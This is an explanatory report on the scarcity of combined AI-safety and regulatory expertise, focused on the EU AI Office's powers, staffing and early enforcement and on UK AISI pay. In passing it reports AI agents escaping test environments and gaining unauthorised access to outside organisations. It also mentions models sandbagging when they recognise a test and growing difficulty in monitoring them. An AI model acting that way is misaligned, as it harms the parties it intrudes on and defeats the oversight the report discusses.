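# The shortage of people who know both AI safety and regulation, and what it does to oversight

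## What the combined expertise is, who has it and where they work

Governments have begun to supervise the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on these companies and allows officials to fine them. The United Kingdom and the United States have public institutes that test models, largely with the companies' consent. This work needs people who can find out what a model can do, and people who can turn that finding into a legal decision, an audit opinion or a binding order. Few people can do both, and AI companies pay far more for them than governments do. It is unclear how much of the weakness of current oversight comes from this shortage, and how much from a lack of money, legal power or political will.

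Technical safety expertise is the ability to test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, judge the results and assess the safeguards. Regulatory expertise is the ability to write rules, gather evidence to a legal standard, run an investigation and defend a decision when someone challenges it. Combined expertise means having both, either in one person or in a team that works closely together.

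### A worked case: did the company break the law?

Suppose a company offers a model in the EU that the AI Act classes as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. This category covers the most capable general models, and their providers have extra safety duties. The company states in its safety report that the model cannot break into a defended computer network without human help. A university group then publishes a test in which the model does so. An official in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on such models, must decide whether the company broke a legal duty.

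A dangerous capability is not an offence in itself. *Article 55* of the Act, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires the provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm) to find and reduce systemic risks. So the official has to show that the company's testing fell short, which is harder than showing that the model is good at hacking.

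The official also cannot simply start an evaluation, which is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the current text of the Act's provision on such tests, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for compliance only where the information it has already demanded from the provider is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. In either case, it must first consult the board of member state representatives. Choosing between these grounds is a lawyer's job, but someone also has to read the company's test logs to know whether they address the university group's result.

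The next step is designing the test, and the main difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted, sets standards for this in its safety and security chapter. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them, companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against deception by the model, and match the resources of people who might misuse it. Testers may give the model more computing time, extra tools, further training, or scaffolding (software that lets it work through a task in many steps).

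The choices testers make change the result a great deal. Some companies report a "pass@5" score, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 score is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Two competent testers can therefore report 10% and 41% for the same model on the same task. An official needs to know which figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can try as often as he likes.

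To run the test, the official needs access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to request source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the machines that host it, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the official's tests. But the decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. An engineer knows to ask for a version without safety filters, since filters can hide a capability, and a lawyer knows how to justify that request so that it survives a challenge. If neither understands the other's part, the request will probably be too narrow to be useful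 or too broad to defend.

Judging whether the result is valid is mostly technical work. The model may have got into the test network because somebody left a password in a file, or it may have recognised the test and held back, in which case a low score is no reassurance. A small number of runs also makes the result imprecise. If the model breaks in on 3 of 20 runs, the observed rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. A statistician cannot decide alone how much uncertainty is acceptable in a finding, because that is a legal question.

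The hardest step is to link the result to the rule. "State of the art" is a legal phrase with technical content that changes over time. If the university group used scaffolding that came out two months after the company finished its tests, the company may well have tested properly, even though the model has the capability. If the scaffolding had been public for a year and the company gave its model ten minutes per task, that looks much more like a breach. The official must reconstruct what good testers were doing at the time, show that the company knew or should have known of it, and explain why the omission matters under the Act. The official may have little time to do this, because the Commission can order urgent interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, and these can include keeping a model off the market.

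If the official still believes there was a breach, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. Under the same regulation, the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for the file. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read most of that file without redactions, under a duty of confidentiality. They will look for the left-over password, the small sample and procedural mistakes. After that, the official has to defend any fine in court, before judges who have probably never run a model evaluation.

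The hearing and the court case mainly require regulatory expertise, with technical staff available. The access request and the link to the rule require technical and regulatory expertise at once, and a shortage of people with both would do the most damage at those two points.

### How many people there are

Nobody counts the people who have both skills. What exists is a set of rough figures for neighbouring groups.

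Around 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and around 500 on non-technical work such as governance, policy research and advocacy. The combined total was about 400 in 2022. These estimates come from lists of organisations and guesses at the staff of each, and they miss people who do safety work in university departments or companies that don't describe themselves that way. The estimate for a single employer can also be far from the true figure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is counted as having 75 people. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the institute itself gave a figure of around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Some of the gap arises because not everyone there works on safety research or policy, but the totals are probably accurate to within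 a factor of two at best.

The 500 non-technical staff are also a poor measure of regulatory expertise as defined above. Many of them write research papers or campaign. Only about 85 worked for the EU, UK or US government bodies on the list, and two of those three bodies have no enforcement powers. People who have run an investigation and defended it against a well-funded company mostly work in competition, data protection or product safety, and they don't appear in any count of the AI safety field.

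MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. For governance jobs, they said the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how rules are made, and much of that knowledge cannot come from reading. For technical jobs, the interviewees saw plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Fellowships may therefore train more than 2,000 people in 2026 without producing many who could lead a case. MATS Research acknowledges that it conducted few governance interviews, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, which drew on a small set of interviews in 2023, also found that technical researchers who could handle loosely framed policy questions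 were especially scarce.

Ordinary companies report something similar. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). The two most common obstacles, at 49% each, were a poor understanding of AI technology and a poor understanding of the obligations that apply to it, which are roughly the two halves of combined expertise. Fewer respondents named a shortage of qualified professionals (31% in the report's chart, 23.5% in its summary). In the older field of privacy, 47% of respondents to a yearly survey by ISACA (2026), another professional association, said that their teams had too few technical staff, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance staff. Most of these people help firms use AI or personal data lawfully and don't test frontier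 models, so the surveys show that the mix of skills is scarce in general but not how many people have it for frontier work.

### Who employs them and what they pay

AI companies employ many of the people with technical safety expertise, along with lawyers and policy staff who deal with regulators every week. Hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research distinguished safety research from building safeguards into a live product without making the product worse, and said that people can study the latter only inside a frontier company. A regulator that wants to judge such safeguards from experience therefore has to hire a former employee of one.

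Among public bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, test models but do not regulate. The AI Office has wide powers but is still building its technical staff. Government as a whole attracts few specialists. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Daniel Ho of Stanford University cited a figure of less than 2% for the share of new AI PhDs entering government, Federal Times reported.

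Independent evaluators, which test a developer's models or examine its safety practices from outside, are much smaller. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best known, had about 31 and 19 people in 2025. Universities and think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI employ most of the rest. They matter more than their size suggests because their staff are more likely to be free of ties to a company. Banks, telecoms firms and consultancies also employ many compliance professionals. Some of them could move into public oversight, but they would first have to learn how to test frontier models.

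Pay is hard to compare because company figures usually include shares, while government figures are salaries. For the US government, *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises a 2024 discussion among people concerned with federal hiring. The participants gave pay grades but no dollar amounts.

| Employer | Reported pay for technical staff | Source |
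|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Packages of $1 million or more are common; a few reach hundreds of millions | Transformer |
| European AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax | Transformer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Above typical civil service pay | Transformer |
| US federal agencies | Some technical hires start at GS-13 to GS-15, the top three grades of the general pay scale | Hague and colleagues |
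| Universities | The AI Office's range would count as a decent salary | Transformer |

A package of $1 million is more than eight times the top of the AI Office's range. Low tax and the wish to do public service narrow the gap, but neither comes close to closing it. The comparison is least fair for people who would never get a seven-figure offer, probably including most lawyers and many evaluators.

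### One public post

Pay is only one of the factors that reduce the number of people in the field who are available for a particular job. The following calculation illustrates this with invented fractions, and only the starting figure has any evidence behind it.

Take the 1,100 people in the field and assume that one in ten has both skills. That leaves 110. Suppose a quarter of them hold the citizenship that the post requires, a third of those would live in the city where it is based, and a quarter of the remainder would accept the salary. Then

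1,100 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 2.3

or about two people in the world, both of whom may already have jobs they like. With kinder assumptions (one in five has both skills, 40% have the right passport, half would move and half would take the pay) the answer is 22. The filters also overlap in real life, since someone who would move to Brussels for a public post is more likely than average to accept public pay, so plain multiplication makes the pool look too small.

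The exercise does show which changes would help most. Under the first set of assumptions, dropping the citizenship rule raises the pool from about two people to nine. No longer requiring one person to have both skills helps more. If the employer asks only for technical safety expertise, the starting figure becomes 600 and the resulting pool is about 12. The employer can then look for a lawyer in the much larger field of competition and product safety law.

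### How a shortage could weaken oversight

A shortage of qualified people could plausibly make oversight worse in at least five ways, but nobody has measured how large these effects are.

The most direct effect of the shortage is reliance on the company's own evidence. In the worked case, the AI Office may test a model for compliance only if the company's information is insufficient. An office without enough testers has a reason to find the paperwork sufficient, because otherwise it must run an evaluation that it cannot staff. The EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluations by independent outsiders, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, notes an exemption for a company that cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. If there are too few evaluators, regulators are left with the company's own tests.

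Delay is a related problem because frontier companies replace their models every few months, and a careful finding about a model nobody uses any more has limited value. Each step of the worked case needs some of the same few people, so two investigations at once could easily take more than twice as long as one.

Officials who are short of testers may also choose their cases by what they can prove. They can fairly easily show that a company missed a deadline or failed to file a document. They would find it much harder to prove, against the company's own experts, that its cyber evaluation was not state of the art. As a result, they would probably bring many cases but avoid the most important questions. There is little record to check this against, because the EU's procedural rules entered into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings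 Implementing Act* (2026).

A regulator can borrow experts instead, but in a small field many of them will have worked for the companies being regulated. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. EU rules try to guard against this. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must weigh any contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. It can also draw on the AI Act's scientific panel, to which it appointed 60 people, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Panel members must have expertise in AI and be independent of every provider, according to *Article 68*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A strict reading of independence excludes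 many of the people who know how frontier models work, but relaxing it lets in people who may hope to return to their old employer.

Companies and the public can both lose trust in a regulator. A company that considers the regulator's testers weaker than its own will contest their findings and voluntarily share less with them. The public may doubt a regulator that makes a visible mistake, or one whose experts all seem to come from industry. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, similarly told Transformer that the EU's safety standards would be credible abroad only if top experts built them.

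### Other explanations

All five of these problems could also arise without a shortage of people. An office with no budget or no right to see the model also relies on company evidence.

A lack of money is the most obvious rival explanation, and it is difficult to separate from a shortage of people. In the IAPP's survey, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient, compared with 77% of those who complained of a shortage of qualified professionals. For any single employer, the shortage seems to be an unwillingness to pay the market price. That explanation is less convincing for governments as a group, because experienced people take years to train, and higher public salaries would at first mostly move the existing ones between employers. Moving them from companies to regulators might still be worth the cost.

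Sometimes there are candidates but no openings. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page that the US standards agency updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. Slow hiring can also put candidates off. At the roundtable that Hague and colleagues summarised, one participant argued that plenty of technologists want to work for the US government but many drop out because hiring takes so long. Many other participants agreed that this was the central problem. Their discussion suggests that slow hiring explains some apparent shortages. It doesn't rule out a shortage of safety specialists, because it concerned AI staff in general, most of whom couldn't run a dangerous-capability test.

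Expertise is also separate from legal power and access to models. An expert team with no right to demand a model can test only what a company chooses to hand over, and can do little with the results except publish them or pass them on. Even with a right of access, a team needs time and computing power. In a sample safety framework for AI companies, METR (2025) listed qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources as separate items, and one can exist without the other.

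Politics may explain more than any of these, since politicians set regulators' budgets and powers. In September 2026, Satariano and Kang described delays in enforcing Europe's AI law and little urgency among US lawmakers in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. A government that doesn't want strict oversight can use the shortage of experts as an excuse.

Different evidence points to each explanation. If an office advertises funded posts at competitive pay, hires quickly and still can't fill them, it probably faces a real shortage of people. If it has no vacancies, the cause is more likely money or politics. If it has skilled staff but their findings change nothing, the first thing to check is whether it has enough legal power.

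### One person or a mixed team

People in the field disagree about whether oversight needs individuals who know both AI safety and regulation, or whether technical and legal specialists can do the job together.

The AI Office relies on teams to combine the two kinds of expertise. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for enforcement staff, has separate profiles for technology specialists and legal officers, who work together in multidisciplinary case teams. For the technologists, a background in law or experience of enforcement is an asset but not a requirement. The lawyers need two or three years of relevant legal experience, depending on their degree, and some knowledge of the legal problems that AI raises. The IAPP found that large companies can also split AI governance into several roles, while small ones look for a single person who can cover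 everything. The EU's rules on access to the file likewise treat the lawyers and technical experts on the company's side as different people. Teams are also far easier to recruit, as the calculation above suggests, and they can keep working when one person takes a job at an AI company.

However, a team can have people with each skill and still fail to combine their knowledge. An engineer may run an excellent test that addresses the wrong legal question, and the lawyer may not notice until the company replies. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that people who design the rules need to understand how developers train and deploy models. The managers who spoke to MATS Research wanted technical people with inside knowledge of government, which suggests that at least some individuals need both skills. A small office is more likely to need both in one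 person, because it may have only one person on a case.

No study seems to have compared the two arrangements in AI oversight, so we can only judge them by reasoning about the tasks. A mixed team whose members talk to each other every day could probably handle most of the worked case. The access request and the link between test and rule are harder to divide, and each case probably needs at least one fairly senior person who can follow both halves of the argument and tell when a colleague has misunderstood. If so, a regulator might need only one such person for every five or ten specialists, rather than a whole staff of them, but these people also get the most tempting offers from industry.

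## The European AI Office: new powers and a small staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel AI companies to hand over information, which neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart can do. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had already applied for a year, but the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. It can now also have a model taken off the EU market. Only half of its staff of about 145 work in the two teams that enforce the AI Act.

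### What each power requires

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers, backed by fines. Each power requires a different mix of skills.

| Power | What the Office may do | What its staff need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other evidence of compliance | Which records a careful developer would keep, and how to word a question so that an evasive answer is obvious |
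| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it, with access that can include source code | How to test a frontier model, and how to justify the access |
| Order measures (Article 93) | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Which change would reduce the risk, and whether the order is proportionate |
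| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | How to prove that a breach was intentional or negligent, and how to defend the decision in court |

Requests for information look like the easiest of these powers to use, and a lawyer could draft one alone. Reading the reply is harder, because a company may send hundreds of pages of test results and someone has to notice which test is missing.

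A case under Article 93 can also end without an order. If a company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed, much as it does in competition cases. This should appeal to a small office because it avoids years of litigation. But it relies heavily on technical judgement, since an official who cannot tell a strong safeguard from a weak one may accept commitments that change very little.

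Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to provide information. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A legal analysis on Mondaq puts it at the full 3% or €15 million, and places the 1% cap in Article 99(5), which covers companies that mislead authorities about AI systems. Mondaq's version is probably right, since it also explains where the lower figure comes from. For Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion, so 1% would be about €3 billion.

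The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also expanded the Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can interview people and inspect premises when overseeing these systems, Mondaq notes. Interviewing an engineer about a failed safeguard also requires expertise in both AI safety and regulation.

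### How many people work there

The original plan for the Office was 140 employees, 60 of whom already worked for the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. Transformer reported that the Office had more than 125 employees in autumn 2025 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 if nobody left. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) counted 145 at the end of July 2026. The staff had therefore grown by about 20 since autumn 2025, while the Office's work had grown much faster.

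The official counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other 73 belong to four other teams. The Commission also set up the Office to work on robotics, innovation policy and AI for the benefit of society, so the total of 145 is a poor measure of its capacity for enforcement.

Several smaller figures have been reported, and at first they look inconsistent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, before the new powers took effect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet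 of SaferAI, a non-profit that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

Virkkunen's figure and Stan's both fit the safety team of 38. Staff numbers change, and one count may include trainees or vacant posts that another leaves out. Touzet's figure is harder to place, because "enforcement" could mean the safety team or the 34 people in regulation and compliance. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, and so would treating 35 as all the relevant staff. The Commission recruits enforcement staff for both teams, so the most useful figure is their combined total of 72. That is an upper limit on the number working on frontier models, because the Office also has duties under the Act's rules on prohibited practices and high-risk systems.

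### Why it has been hard to hire

The AI Office pays far less than AI companies do. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that fixed pay grades make this worse because managers have little room to offer an outstanding candidate more. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, pointed out that the salaries would look good in almost any other sector.

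Contracts are also short. In its summer 2026 call for enforcement staff, the European Commission offered one-year contracts that could be extended to a total of six years. An engineer may need two or three years to learn how to run an investigation, and the Office would then have the engineer's combined expertise for only three or four years before the contract ran out. An AI company or its law firm would be an obvious next employer, which gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate, although the posts come with rules on conflicts of interest. But a fixed term may suit an engineer who wants a few years in public service and would never take a permanent job in Brussels.

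Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a working knowledge of another, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English is ineligible. Baneth also described an unwritten political wish to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI talent was very small to begin with, and that many of these people moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

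Hiring took several months in 2025, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The 2026 procedure doesn't look much quicker. Applicants must register in a central EU database and fill in a separate form. When a vacancy comes up, officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but the Commission doesn't have to offer anyone a job.

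UK AISI competes with the AI Office for the same people. At least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn profiles that Transformer checked. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way, joining the Office's safety unit, which also hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND and Simon Möller from Google. So the Office can attract strong technical people, at least in small numbers.

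The longest delay was in appointing the Lead Scientific Adviser, who supports the testing and evaluation of models. In 2024 Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, urged the Commission to hire from outside, because they thought it very unlikely that its own ranks included a suitable scientist. They also complained that the safety unit had no head, and it still had none in autumn 2025. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, according to The Brussels Times.

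Transformer's account of these troubles is partly out of date. The Office now has more staff and a scientific adviser, and another call for technology specialists closed in March 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Extends AI Act Implementation Deadlines, Scales Enforcement Capacity*. But the summer 2026 call still included the citizenship rule, the standard grades and the six-year limit.

### The 38 extra posts

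News reports differed on whether the Office's expansion had begun. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the Office was already expanding by 38 people who would begin to monitor AI companies. Soares wrote that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The recruitment call supports Soares. It offered about 40 contract jobs during 2027, probably much the same posts, subject to the 2027 budget and the EU's longer-term spending plan. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. Member states and the European Parliament agreed the budget on 11 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal on €211.5b 2027 budget amid taxpayer burden concerns* (2026), but it is unclear whether the final budget includes money for the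 posts. It is safest to describe them as proposed by the Commission but not publicly confirmed.

The call closed on 8 September, and its outcome is also unclear. The jobs were for 2027, so it could not have supplied anyone for the first months of enforcement. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, November 2025) reported that the Office planned to hire another 53 people, partly because the Omnibus would give it more to supervise. The Office took on those extra duties in summer 2026, at least five months before the extra staff could start.

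Money and procedure therefore explain the Office's size in 2026 better than a shortage of experts does. The Office could not fill 38 posts because no budget had yet created them. The Commission also has a wider staffing problem. In its proposal for the 2028–2034 budget, it asks for 2,500 more IT specialists across the EU's authorities and attributes part of the gap to an earlier 5% cut in staff, according to Heise's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

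The adviser's post is different, because the Commission had advertised it and still took 19 months to fill it. The delay could mean that very few people were suitable or that the Commission handled the search badly, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The 2027 recruitment would be a better test. The call sets a minimum level of experience for lawyers but none for technology specialists. If the Office fills its technical posts mainly with recent graduates, it will look well staffed but still be short of senior people.

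### Estimates of how many it needs

Pour Demain, a non-profit that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, has recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who reports the figure, says that Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. He does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so readers cannot check the number from his account.

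Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. Transformer reported no calculation behind this figure either. Those units had 72 people in July 2026. Voss's figure is 2.8 times that number, and Pour Demain's target of 160 is 2.2 times. The gap to Pour Demain's target is actually wider, because some of the 72 do other work. That target is unrelated to the total of about 160 staff that the whole Office hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

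The number of people the Office needs depends heavily on how many companies it tries to watch closely. If ten companies offered models with systemic risk, the safety team's 38 people would come to fewer than four per company, and they would also have to write guidance, build tests and answer letters. If the Office concentrated on the five most capable developers, it would have seven or eight people for each. Touzet recommends something like this, with cyber risks as one possible starting point. But a company outside the chosen group could release a dangerous model while the Office was paying it little attention.

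### Case teams

The Commission's case teams of technologists and lawyers look for possible infringements and investigate them, sometimes jointly with member states. The summer 2026 call describes who would sit on these teams.

The technologists' profile covers ten specialisms, from model evaluation and the security of model weights to computing hardware and forecasting. One of them, the AI audit and compliance specialist, comes close to combining expertise in AI safety and regulation, because the job would involve checking models against legal requirements and identifying gaps. The lawyers must have practical experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations, which they may have gained at a regulator or by advising companies under investigation. Accepting experience from the company side widens the pool of candidates and brings in people who know how companies defend themselves. Paralegals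 would manage the files, and operations specialists would track every exchange with a company and flag missed deadlines and inconsistencies.

This is a sensible way to organise scarce people, and it helps that the Office has almost as many staff in regulation as in safety. But they can cover only a limited number of cases. If each case needed three people from each team full-time, the Office could run 11 cases at once, leaving one person in the regulation team free for other work. The call also doesn't specify who would lead a team.

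### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is well placed to know because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office. His date is also more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and 24 August was a Monday, though the requests may have gone out on more than one day.

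One group of requests, on safety, covered model security, evaluation by independent outsiders, and how companies monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group concerned training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

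Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead describes the answers of more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, as being about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more plausible because only a few companies build models with systemic risk, whereas every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. If "simple request" meant the same for model providers, the Office began with its mildest tool. Mondaq, however, treats requests to model providers as binding and warns of fines for ignoring them.

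Later requests dealt with two incidents from summer 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, and more staff would not help if it doesn't.

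In November the Commission was asking both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Office has shown signs of competence. It acted quickly, identified companies that had not published their summaries, and refused to settle for voluntary disclosures. Its question about monitoring suggests that someone there follows the technical research. Mätzler, who works on the companies' side, thought the first requests were less simple than their title implied and that the Office had "done its homework".

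So far, though, the Office has mainly asked companies about themselves. This is partly unavoidable, because only OpenAI has the full records of what its agents did, and even a regulator with 500 engineers would have to ask for them. The size and skill of the staff matter more when the Office must decide whether to believe the answer. If a company says its new monitoring system catches nearly all attempts to escape a test environment, the Office can check the claim only by testing the system or by examining the company's tests very closely. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain similarly complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

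The Office hasn't avoided the harder subject of safety, since it sent its safety questions in the same round as the copyright requests. The copyright requests do also fit the worry that an understaffed regulator will pursue whatever is easiest to prove, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

The Office has other sources of information besides the companies' own answers. It has set up a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. A well-documented complaint from such a business can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry. A tip from a company engineer could be more useful than a long formal reply, if someone at the Office understands it and has time to follow it up.

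The signatories of the open letter wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, which suggests that it had taken none of these steps by late November 2026. This alone does not show that the Office is unable to take them. The Commission had said in advance that it would still prefer to assess compliance through technical discussions with companies. Christoph notes that when the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The team responsible for that law was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases.

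Political pressure could also hold the Commission back. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law in 2026, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened the bloc with serious consequences. If the Commission hesitated to fine an American AI company, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it lacked evidence, lacked staff or feared the political response.

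### The Scientific Panel and other help

The Office gets outside technical expertise mainly from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, and by November Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair. Its members can raise alerts about systemic risks and carry out evaluations for the Office. Virkkunen has cited the panel's recommendations as one of the EU's tools for dealing with AI systems that escape control.

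The panel of 60 experts probably adds much less technical knowledge to the 38-person safety team than its size suggests. The panel covers AI in general, so perhaps only a handful of members could lead a test of whether a frontier model can break into a computer network. The independence rule narrows the choice further, and a formal alert creates work for the same small team it is meant to help. Christoph thinks independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

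The panel also provides only technical expertise, not regulatory expertise, so the Office's own officials still have to prove any breach of the Act. The same is true of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission.

### National authorities

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on another firm's model. The shortage of experts makes this look like a good decision, because few member states could assemble even a small team to test frontier models. The EU's data protection law instead relies on national authorities in 27 countries, some of which have been criticized for having too few resources and making inconsistent decisions.

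Even with central enforcement, the AI Office competes with national authorities for staff. The Commission expects member states to give their authorities enough resources, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Those authorities will also want people who understand both AI and investigations. They have more time to find such people because the Omnibus postponed most rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028. They will therefore probably be recruiting in 2027, when the AI Office hopes to fill its own 40 jobs.

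## The UK AI Security Institute: many experts and no regulatory powers

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 38 people in the AI Office's safety team, but it has less legal power than the AI Office. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or answer a question. The British government announced the institute in November 2023 and has still not passed a law on frontier models. Older regulators enforce the existing laws that apply to AI, and their staffing problems differ from the institute's.

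### How the institute hires

The institute pays technical experts about twice what civil servants normally earn by adding an allowance to an ordinary salary. A senior job advertisement, apparently from the institute and reposted on the job site Jobijoba, offers £145,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a similar advertisement on Jobs Radar.

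Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the government counts the institute's technical pay as research and development, which falls under capital spending. British departments budget for capital spending separately from day-to-day costs, which normally include salaries. Managers can therefore pay technical staff more without taking money from the budget that covers ordinary officials.

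The allowance costs the government fairly little. If 100 technical staff all received the largest allowance, it would cost about £7.6 million a year. That is less than 12% of the institute's annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts at about £66 million. Staff receive a smaller pension contribution than they would if the whole package counted, because the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only. At the top of the range, the contribution is about £20,000 a year instead of £42,000.

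A regulator would find this arrangement hard to copy, because it works only for jobs that count as research. Those clearly include testing a model, but probably not preparing a legal case against its developer.

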